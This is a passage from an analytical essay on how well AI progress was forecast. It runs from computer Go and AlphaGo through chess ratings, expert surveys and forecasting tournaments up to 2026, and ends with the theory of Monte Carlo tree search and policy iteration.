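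On 19 December Martin Müller, who in 1998 had given a leading program 29 stones and won, wrote in *Martin's Computer Go Adventures* that the progress in move prediction was very promising for Monte Carlo programs. His judgement of the method was sound, but he gave no date. Nobody had yet measured how prediction accuracy affects playing strength, so the rise from 44% to 55% in ten days was little help in estimating how many stones a program would gain. Ito (伊藤), in *ディープラーニングを用いたコンピュータ囲碁*, a 2016 article on deep learning in Go, treats the move-prediction papers as signs of what was coming, but adds that AlphaGo went beyond what computer Go researchers had expected. They were surprised by a network that could evaluate a position, which the 2014 papers had not attempted.

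By the winter of 2015–16, the new networks were raising the ranks of Go programs. One or two people at Facebook built darkforest, which combined a move-prediction network with tree search and reached a solid 5 dan on KGS, a gain of two or three ranks in a few months. An experimental version of Zen, reportedly also using a neural network, reached 7 dan on 28 January 2016, the day after DeepMind announced the win over Fan Hui. yoyoma remarked that Zen's rank would have been the biggest news in computer Go for four years if it had come two days earlier. Forum members doubted the rank at first because most of Zen's games had been against weaker players with a handicap, but within three days it had beaten two 6-dans, two 7-dans and two 8-dans.

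The slowdown was ending before the public had heard of AlphaGo. A forecaster who redrew the trend line in mid-January 2016 would have moved the predicted date earlier again, though probably not as early as that March.

### How much of the jump was hardware

The programs on these graphs ran on very different machines. Writing about AI in general a month before DeepMind's announcement, Brundage (2015) argued in *Modeling Progress in AI* that the idea of a single "state of the art" is misleading. He said forecasters should separately track the best result on an ordinary computer and the best result on the largest available cluster, along with how much data and human effort went into each.

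Brundage then applied it to DeepMind's published tests. He could find no Go program then in use that ran on more than about 36 ordinary processors (CPUs). DeepMind had tested AlphaGo on hardware ranging from 48 CPUs and one graphics chip (GPU), which runs neural networks quickly, to 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs. With one GPU, its Elo rating was around 2,200, which made it only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and the older Zen, and possibly no stronger than the new Zen. On the largest setup, the same program was rated well over 3,000, so extra hardware alone took it from strong amateur to professional level.

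Brundage concluded from this that the size of the jump on the graph depends partly on when somebody decides to spend the money. Ten or twenty years before AlphaGo, computers were too slow for anyone to build a superhuman player with its algorithms. If DeepMind had waited another ten or twenty years, the first serious attempt might have gone straight from amateur to superhuman strength.

It is less clear that the money had to come from Google. Lee and colleagues give a rating of 2,890 for AlphaGo on a single machine with eight GPUs, and 3,140 for the cluster version. The cluster was rated about 940 points above the one-GPU version, and about 690 of those points came from the step from one GPU to eight. Facebook's largest version of darkforest used 64 GPUs. AlphaGo's single machine was far stronger with only eight, although it had more CPUs. Go programmers had also used large machines before,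 and these had not been enough. MoGo had 3,200 processor cores in 2008, when it won with nine stones.

Lee and colleagues estimate how long a team with four GPUs would have needed to train AlphaGo. DeepMind trained its three networks for 29 days on 50 GPUs, so four would need about a year. Generating the self-play data would take another 2,411 days. For that second figure, they assumed 100 simulated games from each of the 30 million positions, but DeepMind trained the value network on the result of a single game for each position. Generating one game per position would take about 24 days. No small team knew exactly what to build, but one that did, and that got every setting right first time, could perhaps have trained AlphaGo in a little over a year.

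Brundage's projection that longer thinking time alone might bring AlphaGo up to Lee's level came from the same tests. It assumed that extra computing would keep helping as much as it had so far. Measurements Grace had collected on earlier Go programs gave a reason to doubt this, since a doubling of computing added around 100 Elo points in the middle of the range and less at the top. Brundage admitted that the returns might fall, but argued that a naive model is often better than no model. The projection was about 240 points too low by DeepMind's later ratings, which is unsurprising because it left out five months of improvements to the program.

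### Did AlphaGo break the trend?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI could improve very suddenly, regards AlphaGo as a discontinuity, a jump well beyond what the earlier trend implied. Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes him as writing that AlphaGo contained "a very small amount of innovation" relative to earlier AI technology and yet broke the trend in Go performance. In his view, AlphaGo had plenty of technical precursors, but a graph of their playing strength would not show a smooth rise to AlphaGo's level. He argues more generally that a program with 19 of the 20 necessary ideas may have hardly any of the ability, rather than 95% of it, until the last idea is added.

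Brundage thinks people compared AlphaGo with the wrong trend. The earlier trend was based on programs that individuals and small groups had written for modest machines. DeepMind had a much larger team, which included experts in computer Go, as well as far more hardware and a large collection of games, so a forecaster should have expected it to beat that trend. Brundage allows that AlphaGo may have come a few years earlier than the unadjusted trend implied. He writes that it "isn't obvious" whether AlphaGo also beat a trend properly adjusted for these advantages, because hardly anyone was trying to work one out.

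AlphaGo's unadjusted lead over Crazy Stone and Zen was more than four stones, since it gave each program four stones and still won 77% and 86% of the games, respectively. At Grace's rate of one stone a year, that jump is worth more than four years of progress. At the 2012–2015 rate, it is worth more than fourteen. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, one of a series of studies of sudden progress, looks for jumps worth at least ten years of the previous trend. AlphaGo could meet or miss that threshold, depending on which years one uses to measure the rate.

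Brundage's adjustment is reasonable, but it is easy to abuse. After a surprise, someone can nearly always find an input that had also risen and say that adjusting for it removes the surprise. The adjustment would help forecasters only if they had chosen it beforehand and could also predict the inputs, and in 2014 few people outside Google knew how much the company planned to spend on Go. Yudkowsky's argument has a different weakness, which is that his passage counts only the amount of new technology, and even a small amount can take a lot of work.

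Issawiki raises the question of whether there was a jump inside DeepMind, and the answer could settle part of this. If the team tried many designs and each was a little stronger than the last, progress was gradual and the public saw it all at once. If one change produced most of the strength, Yudkowsky's reading looks better. AlphaGo was still improving very fast between the Fan Hui and Lee matches, but we can't tell from that how it improved in the months before.

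Other Go programs provide a rough comparison. In July 2016 Uberdude, a forum member, suggested in *Zen beats pro with 2 stones handicap, another at EGC?* setting aside DeepMind's "helicopter airlift onto the summit" and looking at these programs instead. Zen beat a 9-dan professional with three stones in March 2016 and another with two in July. In November it took one game of three from Chikun Cho with no handicap. The other programs thus went from needing a four-stone handicap to needing none within a year, after four years without improvement. By then their developers had all been able to read how DeepMind had done it, so this doesn't show that AlphaGo was less than a year ahead. Their quick progress fits both Yudkowsky's view that a few ideas can make a great difference and Brundage's view that neural networks had already restarted the trend.

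Progress looks gradual over a longer period. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) estimates that programs took more than thirty years to get from the level of a human beginner to beyond the best human. The dispute is about the last few stones of improvement, which determine when a program beats a champion.

### The steadier record in chess

Chess shows what the graph of Go strength might have looked like with better measurement and more competition. The Swedish Chess Computer Association plays programs against one another in thousands of games on standard hardware and publishes their Elo ratings. The top program's rating rose fairly smoothly from 1985 to 2007, by about 50 points a year. AI Impacts found no jump between 1984 and 2018 equal to ten years of progress at the previous rate. The largest, in 2008, was equal to four years.

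Part of that jump came from a change in how the programs were tested. In 2008 the association moved some programs to much faster computers and, at the same time, added a strong new program, Deep Rybka 3. Grace notes that the average program on the list gained 120 points then. At 50 points a year, a four-year jump is about 200 points, so the new computers may account for more than half of it. The rest seems to be real improvement, because two other rating lists also showed a jump around that time, with no change in hardware.

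AlphaGo's rating rose by about 1,700 points in the nineteen months between its matches against Fan Hui and Ke Jie. At their usual rate of improvement, chess programs would have needed 34 years to gain as much. The two rating scales are not strictly comparable, and ratings from games between closely related programs may exaggerate AlphaGo's gain, but no plausible correction would make the two rates similar.

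Money can't fully explain the difference. Grace's sources for the earlier decades include Deep Blue, which was also a large corporate project, and she still found the chess record smooth on the scale of years from the 1960s until about 2008. A more likely reason is that chess programs used the same basic method throughout. Faster computers and better tuning each added a little to a search that already worked. This is probably why Levy's 1986 graph was off by only three years.

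### Dates without methods

Go programs changed their basic method twice in the period these lines cover. Pascutto's *Trends and Observations in Computer Go* describes progress before 2006 as a snail's pace, until Monte Carlo tree search sped it up. The record of the Ing prizes is consistent with this, since no program won the next one after 1997, at nine stones, before the contest ended in 2000. From about 2000 to 2006, faster processors hardly helped because Go programs could not use the extra power. A trend line drawn in 1997 gave a date only five years too early because a new method later made up some of the lost ground.

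A blog post listing Zen's ranks raised the possibility that the same version of Zen might become world champion on a machine a few orders of magnitude faster. In *Provocative Question*, a forum thread from the month of the Takemiya games, Althofer recalled that several programmers had expected Monte Carlo search to reach its limit fairly soon. He had believed them, but Zen's wins left him unsure. Another player in the thread wrote that reaching solid professional strength would require a new approach, because nobody had yet found a good way to evaluate positions.

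That player was right about the obstacle, and the slowdown suggests that the programmers were right about the ceiling, if a little early. The line through Zen's ranks still gave nearly the right year, but only because neural networks replaced the method that had produced those ranks. Extending a line past the limits of the current method assumes that somebody will find the next one in time. For Go, that assumption held well enough that a line extended from 1997 gave the date of the victory to within about five years, and one extended from 2012 came much closer. Anyone who fitted the line to a pause between methods got a badly wrong date.

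Zen's ranks gave a forecaster in 2012 no reason to look at neural networks. The move-prediction papers of December 2014 pointed to the right method, but a forecaster could not have worked out from those papers alone the year it would succeed.

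## Surveys and forecasting tournaments since AlphaGo

Brundage had found no rigorous survey of what experts expected from computer Go. Two months after AlphaGo beat Lee, a team led by Katja Grace, who had measured the progress of Go programs in 2013, began a survey about AI in general that came much closer to being rigorous. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that the team contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and that 352 of them answered between 3 May and 28 June 2016.

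The team asked when 32 milestones would become feasible, and at least 24 people answered each question. Some respondents gave the years by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Others gave the chance that it would be feasible within a fixed number of years. The two versions of the question are logically equivalent, but people answered them differently. Nobody knew which version produced better forecasts, so the team averaged them and reported the year in which the combined probability reached 50%.

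### Four questions about games

In June 2023 Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, judged which milestones AI had reached. Four of them concerned games.

| Milestone in the 2016 survey | Median forecast | Reached by June 2023? |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 3.6 years (about 2020) | Yes, in 2019 |
| Play new levels of Angry Birds better than the best humans | 3 years (2019) | No |
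| Beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time | 6 years (2022) | No |
| Beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as they have played | 17.6 years (about 2034) | No |

The poker forecast was very good. In 2019 a program called Pluribus beat a group of players that included a World Series champion. To meet the criterion, a program only had to play well enough to win the World Series, without having to enter it. The StarCraft criterion was stricter, because a program that beat most professionals but usually lost to the champion would have failed. The experts had been 90% sure that AI would succeed by 2023 at Angry Birds, a game about knocking down towers with a catapult. They may have been right that it was feasible, which was the actual question, but a judge can only see whether somebody has done it, and probably few people were trying.

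The Go forecast was about beating the best players after training on only as many games as they had played. Without that condition it would look absurd, since AlphaGo had already won. Grace and colleagues told respondents that AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, while Lee had probably played 50,000 in his life. AlphaGo Zero also relied on enormous amounts of self-play, so it did not come close to meeting the condition.

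The forecasts depend on how one analyses the survey answers. Alexander gives the median for the Go question as 2024.5, about nine years earlier than the published paper does. For AI writing a good high-school history essay, he gives 2023 and praises the experts for getting it exactly right, but the paper gives 2026. He probably took the median of the raw answers, while the paper's figures come from fitting a curve to each person's answers and averaging the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement calls.

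### The same questions six years later

Alexander counted six milestones that the 2016 experts had placed too early and six that they had placed too late, as one would hope from unbiased forecasters. He admits that the grading is subjective, and his tables are inconsistent about whether AI had reached two of the milestones.

Grace's team repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with 738 respondents, most of them new, and these forecasts look much less accurate. By June 2023 AI had reached nine milestones earlier than the new median dates and none later. It had already reached three of the nine when the team asked. The experts expected a program to play poker at World Series level in 2027, eight years after Pluribus. Perhaps they assumed the question meant something harder. That doesn't explain their forecasts for the five milestones that ChatGPT reached three months after the survey closed,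 which they had expected to take four to ten years.

The score of nine to nothing is still unfair to the experts, because the earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024 (for Angry Birds, again), so no forecast could have proved too optimistic by June 2023. A better test is to count the milestones reached before the date by which the experts gave them even a 10% chance. Eight of the nine were, while well-calibrated experts should have had about three such surprises among 32 milestones. Eight is clearly too many, though ChatGPT caused several of them at once, and those should not count as separate errors.

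Alexander suspects that many respondents were expressing how hard a task sounded. If respondents always translate "fairly hard" into "six years", the forecast date moves one year later every year. Between 2016 and 2022 the typical milestone date moved three years later, halfway between staying fixed and moving the full six years. The good results of 2016 may therefore have been partly luck.

The survey's question about human-level AI supports this suspicion. In 2016 respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. When the team asked about every occupation instead, the date was 2138. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a survey from late 2019 with a slightly easier definition, put the date for tasks at 2060, and so did the 2022 round. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the next round, which surveyed 2,778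 researchers in the autumn of 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. As VentureBeat noted, the date moved to 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous round. That is a large revision for one year of news, especially since the date had barely moved in the previous six years.

### A tournament for people with a record

AI researchers are not trained forecasters, but professional forecasters have also predicted AI progress. In 2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt paid a group of them to predict the best scores on four benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), they greatly underestimated progress on MATH, which consists of competition problems, and MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exams from school to professional level. By mid-2022 the best score on MATH was 50.3%, far into the upper tail of their predictions.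 The forecasts were too low again in Steinhardt's next contest. But progress was slower than forecasters had expected on a benchmark that tested whether image-recognition programs could resist deliberately misleading pictures.

The Forecasting Research Institute then ran a much larger contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear war made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October, a month before the release of ChatGPT. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that the two groups had given to what happened in AI.

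| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

One event that happens despite a 2.3% forecast is weak evidence of poor forecasting, since about one in 43 such events should happen. Four results with an average forecast of 9.7% are harder to explain as bad luck. But all four came from the rapid improvement of large language models, so the superforecasters may have made one large mistake rather than four independent ones.

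The Olympiad question also resolved by a narrow margin. Systems from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that those five happened to be no harder than problems AI could already solve, while the sixth was far harder than any it had solved. With a slightly harder exam, the superforecasters' 2.3% forecast would have looked reasonable, at least until the next summer, when several systems got full marks.

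The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI, but across all 38 questions the two groups were almost equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a formula that simply extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual, but it didn't beat the formula either. Many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen, which are easy for such a formula to predict, so the comparison doesn't show that a trend line would have predicted the Olympiad result.

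### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Forecasters did much better in a survey that the website AI Digest ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared the 421 respondents' median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human expert baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
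| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

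The respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and social media, and half of them expected AI to exceed humans at every task by 2030. Their benchmark forecasts might have been good only because they generally expect fast progress and the year was a fast one. However, the respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than the others. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) also notes that OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was still open. The announcement raised the best reported FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, which made the FrontierMath question much easier for anyone who answered afterwards.

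Some forecasters overestimated progress. In March 2025, Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) also listed a community median forecast of 64.7% for FrontierMath at the end of that year, more than twenty percentage points above the result.

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began in June 2025 with more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Only 23% of the experts expected AI to have essentially mastered the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2030. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) describes his own forecasts on the panel, which were more optimistic than most. In August 2025 he predicted a score of 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best system reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

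The panel made a similar error on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives a median expert forecast of 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The panel also forecast the longest task AI could complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Most members expected three hours by the end of 2026, and AI reached that length in April.

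### Mathematics

The largest errors were about mathematics. In 2016 the median forecast was that AI would take almost 34 years to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, an American university contest, and 43 years to routinely prove theorems fit for top journals. The second task included choosing the theorems and working autonomously, so it is harder than producing a proof on request.

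In December 2024 Grace's project ran its survey again, with 1,580 researchers taking part (AI Impacts, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*). Todd reports that their median date for AI solving a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. The Millennium Prize problems are seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. In the 2023 round the median answer had been 27 years, or about 2050. If the two figures are comparable, the median date moved about four years later during a year of rapid progress. This is the pattern Alexander described, in which people keep predicting that an advance is the same number of years away.

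In September 2026 OpenAI published a 166-page solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The survey's median forecast was therefore about 28 years too late. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) writes that both people and AI made crucial contributions, and that the solution built on work by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

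How much those human contributions matter depends on the question. LEAP asked for the chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem or substantially assist in solving one, and the Navier–Stokes result clearly meets that wording. LEAP's experts said 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires an AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. A later forecast was reasonable for this question, because a strict judge could deny that the September solution counts and journals are slow. The median forecast was August 2035 in the summer of 2025 and December 2035 the following June, but fewer than twenty people had made a forecast, so it is a poor guide to wider opinion.

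*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts a proof completed two months later, on 16 November 2026, by Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The Lean community, which maintains software for checking proofs, verified the proof. Just before the announcement, the Metaculus forecast for the date was about 2035, and as recently as July it had been in the 2040s. When a forecaster asked Claude about a 40-day window, it put the chance at 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated.

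A forecaster in July could not have known the route to the proof, because Alpöge's timeline of the advances that led to it starts with an OpenAI result announced on 6 October. But some people named much earlier dates. *An AI-human collaboration may solve a Millennium Prize mathematics problem by 2028*, a note on an interview with the founders of the AI company Harmonic, gives 2028 for a Millennium problem and 2029 for the Riemann hypothesis. Even these dates were two or three years late. Todd singles out Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as one of the few who foresaw the progress in mathematics. Schmidt made the forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

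Within a week of the proof, a betting market's implied probability that P versus NP would be settled before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. (P versus NP is the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check.) Mowshowitz thought 5% had been too low but called the jump an overreaction.

### Forecasts that came too early

Some forecasters expected too much of AI. In December 2024 Elon Musk wrote that AI was increasingly likely to surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. At the end of 2025, the best system still failed more than a quarter of OSWorld's simple computer tasks. Todd finds that the leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. He reckons that when they promised something in six months, someone who expected it in six to eighteen months would have done pretty well. This rule is loose, and Todd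 chose which promises to score, but an error of a year is small compared with the researchers' error of 28 years in mathematics.

The scenario *AI 2027*, which describes an unusually fast path to superhuman AI, overestimated the pace of events but underestimated revenue. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. *AI 2027* projected that the leading company would have annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, but Anthropic's had already reached around $65 billion.

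Outside AI, the forecasters in the 2022 tournament overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the experts expected 0.60 million. So the forecasters' underestimates of AI progress did not come from a general habit of underestimating new technology. In both fields the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture.

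### Why so many forecasts were too slow

Todd attributes his early errors mainly to giving too much weight to an old trend. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster pace would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster pace continued. The revenue forecasts in the AI Digest survey fit this account, since many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, and it grew by a factor of 4.8. But a forecast between the two trends was a sensible response to the uncertainty of early 2025, and it would have looked wise if progress had slowed. In computer Go, for example, programmers who extended the fast trend of 2012 would have been disappointed for three years.

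Todd's other explanation is that he misread percentage scores. He had treated a rise from 2% to 4% as two points, but on a logarithmic scale it is as large as a rise from 10% to 20%. A score cannot keep doubling as it nears 100%, so a better measure for the whole range is the odds of solving a problem, *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the score. FrontierMath went from 2% to 40.7% in about a year, which multiplied the odds by 34. By September 2026, the score was 94%. At the end of 2025, a forecaster would have predicted about 90% for that date by assuming the odds would keep growing at the same rate, but only about 70% by adding percentage points at the old rate.

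This is impressive, but the calculation depends heavily on its starting point. If the forecaster had started from o3's 24%, announced only weeks after the survey opened, the odds would have grown about 2.2-fold in the year, and the forecast for September 2026 would have been about 55%. Extrapolating in percentage points instead of odds gives almost the same answer. So, as with the lines through Zen's ranks, the right scale helps only a forecaster who also extrapolates from the right period.

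Some forecasts were also out of date. Mowshowitz points out that many Metaculus users don't keep their forecasts updated, so the site's real expectation for the Riemann hypothesis was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, though still much later than 2026. Crowds can be very accurate when people do update. Metaculus' *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021) closed with a median of 95% against a result of 94.8%, although it stayed open until the day it resolved and so has the same weakness as the closing figure for the Lee match. Old information affected surveys too. The $4.7 billion in the AI Digest survey included an OpenAI figure from August, and the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, still far below the $30.4 billion the companies reached. Outdated forecasts can't explain the LEAP results either,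 since the panel gave new answers and AI overtook some of them almost immediately.

The record may also look more one-sided than it is, because people write retrospectives about surprises. Todd's covers eighteen months of extraordinary progress, while slower progress than forecast, as with Angry Birds, attracts less interest. The AI Digest survey is a useful check because its organisers chose the questions beforehand and Epoch AI scored all of them. The median forecast on its five benchmarks was almost exact twice, too low twice and too high once, which is a much milder failure than the usual accounts suggest.

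For mathematics, however, hindsight is not a good excuse, because people picked the tests long before anyone knew how they would turn out. Aaronson recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues named the Millennium problems as a warning sign they would take seriously, and Yudkowsky says that people had long singled out the Riemann hypothesis in the same way.

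## What theorems say about search and learning by self-play

The forecasts discussed so far rested on judgement or past trends. A theorem about a method is a different kind of evidence, because it can apply to a program that nobody has run yet. By the time DeepMind tested AlphaGo in 2015, mathematicians had studied reinforcement learning for decades and AlphaGo's kind of tree search for about ten years.

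### The rule for exploring moves

Monte Carlo tree search has to decide, many thousands of times, which move to try next. If it always tries the move with the best average so far, it may drop a good move after one unlucky result. If it spreads its tries evenly, it wastes most of them. A gambler has the same problem with a row of slot machines that pay out at different, unknown rates. In 2006 Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, took a rule that works well for slot machines and applied it separately at every position in the search tree. They called the method UCT. At each position, the search picks the move with the highest value of

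*average result* + √(2 ln *N* / *n*),

where *N* is the number of times the search has visited the position and *n* is the number of times it has tried the move from there. Suppose the search has visited a position 1,000 times. Move A has an average of 0.55 from 900 tries, so its bonus is 0.12 and its total is 0.67. Move B has an average of only 0.45, but from 100 tries, so its bonus is 0.37 and its total is 0.82. The search tries B. A move's bonus shrinks as the search tries it, but ln *N* keeps growing, so the search never gives up on any move for good.

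Kocsis and Szepesvári's main theorem covers problems that last a fixed number of moves. As the number of tries grows, the chance that UCT picks the wrong first move falls to zero. The proof works backward from the end of the game. At the last move, each choice is like a slot machine with fixed odds. One move earlier, the payout from each choice depends on a search that chooses badly at first and then improves, so the average payout drifts. They argued that this drift shrinks fast enough for the rule to keep working, and repeated the argument back to the first move.

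The theorem gives little idea of how long this takes. One of the formulas behind it limits the chance of a wrong choice to a constant times *t*^(−ρΔ²/2592), where *t* is the number of tries, Δ is the gap between the best move and the next best, and ρ is an unspecified positive constant. If ρ is 1 and the gap is 0.1, halving this limit takes about 10^78,000 times as many tries. UCT did far better in the paper's experiments on small artificial games, where the number of tries needed grew roughly as *B*^(*D*/2), for *B* moves at each turn and *D* turns. But for a game the size of Go, with about 250 moves at each turn and 150 turns, that is 250^75, or about 10^180.

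The proof was also incomplete. Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, found that a key step treats some random quantities as independent when they are not. They doubted that anyone could prove the step as stated, because the averages probably converge more slowly than it requires. They proved the conclusion for a different bonus, proportional to *N*^(1/4)/*n*^(1/2), in one-player problems without chance events. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) cites work from 2025 that extends this result to problems with chance events. So anyone in 2015 who cited the 2006 theorem as a guarantee for Go programs was relying on a faulty proof, though this didn't affect how well the programs played.

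### How slow the search can be

*Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007), published a year after UCT appeared, describes a problem on which UCT is extremely slow. A player faces 20 successive decisions and can stop or go on at each one. Stopping at the first decision gives a reward of 0.95, stopping at the second gives 0.90, and so on down to 0 at the last. Going on every time gives a reward of 1.

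Early in the search, stopping immediately looks best. To find the reward of 1, the search has to choose the worse-looking move 20 times in a row, and the bonus for a neglected move grows very slowly. Coquelin and Munos showed that before the search can visit one decision *m* times, it has to visit the previous decision at least *e*^(*m*/800) times. This holds at every step of the chain, so the exponentials are nested.

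They also tried a larger bonus, √(√*N*/*n*), and calculated that the search would still need at least 10^156,837 tries. That figure is wrong because, as Orseau and Munos (2024) report in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, the derivation has a sum of 1 + 2 + 3 where it should have 1 + 2 + 4. The corrected proof gives a smaller number that is still far too large to be practical. With 25 decisions, the search needs more than 10^100 tries, while checking every branch of a full tree of that depth would take 2^25, or about 34 million.

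The result is a reason to worry about long sacrifices, in which every move looks worse than the last until the final one brings the reward. Go has sacrifices too, but strong players find them, presumably because Go positions, unlike the chain, contain some hint along the way.

Coquelin and Munos proposed rules that avoid this failure. One of them uses a much larger bonus near the start of the game. As a result, it tries both first moves almost equally often for a time that grows exponentially with the length of the game, even if one move leads only to wins and the other only to losses. In a game of 150 moves it would never get past this stage, so a Go program that used this rule would have been useless.

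MoGo used UCT in its nine-stone win in 2008, although a forecaster who took the 2007 result as a guide to Go would have expected little from UCT. Researchers noticed this mismatch well before AlphaGo. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) notes that these exponential results do not explain UCT's success in games such as Go, where a program has time for only a limited number of tries. In *To UCT, or not to UCT?*, Domshlak and Feldman used theory and experiments to argue that UCT was unlikely to be the best form of tree search for choosing moves during play.

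### AlphaGo's own rule

AlphaGo did not use UCT. Its full rule replaces the constant η in the lecture notes' simplified version with *c* × √*N*, so the search picks the move with the highest value of

*Q*(*a*) + *c* × *P*(*a*) × √*N* / (1 + *n*(*a*)),

where *Q*(*a*) is still the average result, *P*(*a*) the policy network's probability and *c* a constant. The bonus has no logarithm, and it shrinks in proportion to the number of tries instead of its square root. Shah and colleagues call AlphaGo Zero's bonus qualitatively similar to theirs, but their theorem does not cover it, because none of the bonuses it allows shrinks that fast.

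The most important change is that AlphaGo's search multiplies each move's bonus by the policy network's probability for that move. UCT tries every move at least once, but AlphaGo's search may not. Suppose *c* is 2, the network gives a move a probability of 0.001, and the search initially values the move at 0.2 below its current best move. The move's bonus is then 0.002 × √*N*, so the search first tries it after about 10,000 visits to the position. With a probability of 0.0001, it takes about a million. Given unlimited time, AlphaGo's search would still try every move to which the network gives a nonzero probability, but no game lasts long enough for that to help.

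Orseau and Munos proved that AlphaGo's search rule can also be extremely slow, needing more than 10^200 tries on a chain of 20 decisions. But their proof assumes that the policy network gives both moves a probability of one half at every step, so it doesn't guide the search at all. A network that strongly favoured continuing along the chain would lead the search to the end almost at once. AlphaGo's strength came largely from its networks, but a theorem that covers every possible network has to include those that give no guidance.

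### Improving play round by round

The other half of AlphaGo was learning, and the relevant theory is policy iteration. A policy is a rule that fixes a player's move in every position. Policy iteration starts with any policy and repeats two steps. First, it computes the value of every position if the player follows the current policy from there on. Then it builds a new policy that always makes the best move according to those values.

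If the values are exact, a round of this cannot make play worse. Suppose the player makes one move by the new policy and then returns to the old one. The result is at least as good as before, because the new policy picks the move with the best value. The same is true if the player uses the new policy for two moves, or three, and so on until it has replaced the old one entirely. If there are finitely many policies, repeated rounds eventually reach perfect play.

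Nobody can compute exact values for the 10^170 positions of Go, so the question is how much errors matter. Scherrer and Lesner (2012), in *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, state the standard answer. Let δ be the largest error in any position's value. Let γ be a discount factor slightly below 1, so that a reward *t* steps away counts γ^*t* as much as a reward now. In the long run, the policy falls short of perfect play by at most

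2γδ / (1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.0198/0.0001 = 198. If values range from −1 for a sure loss to 1 for a sure win, no policy can fall short by more than 2, so the bound rules nothing out. Lowering it to 0.1 would require the largest error to be about 0.000005. An average error that small would not be enough, because the bound depends on the worst-judged position, even if that position never comes up in a game.

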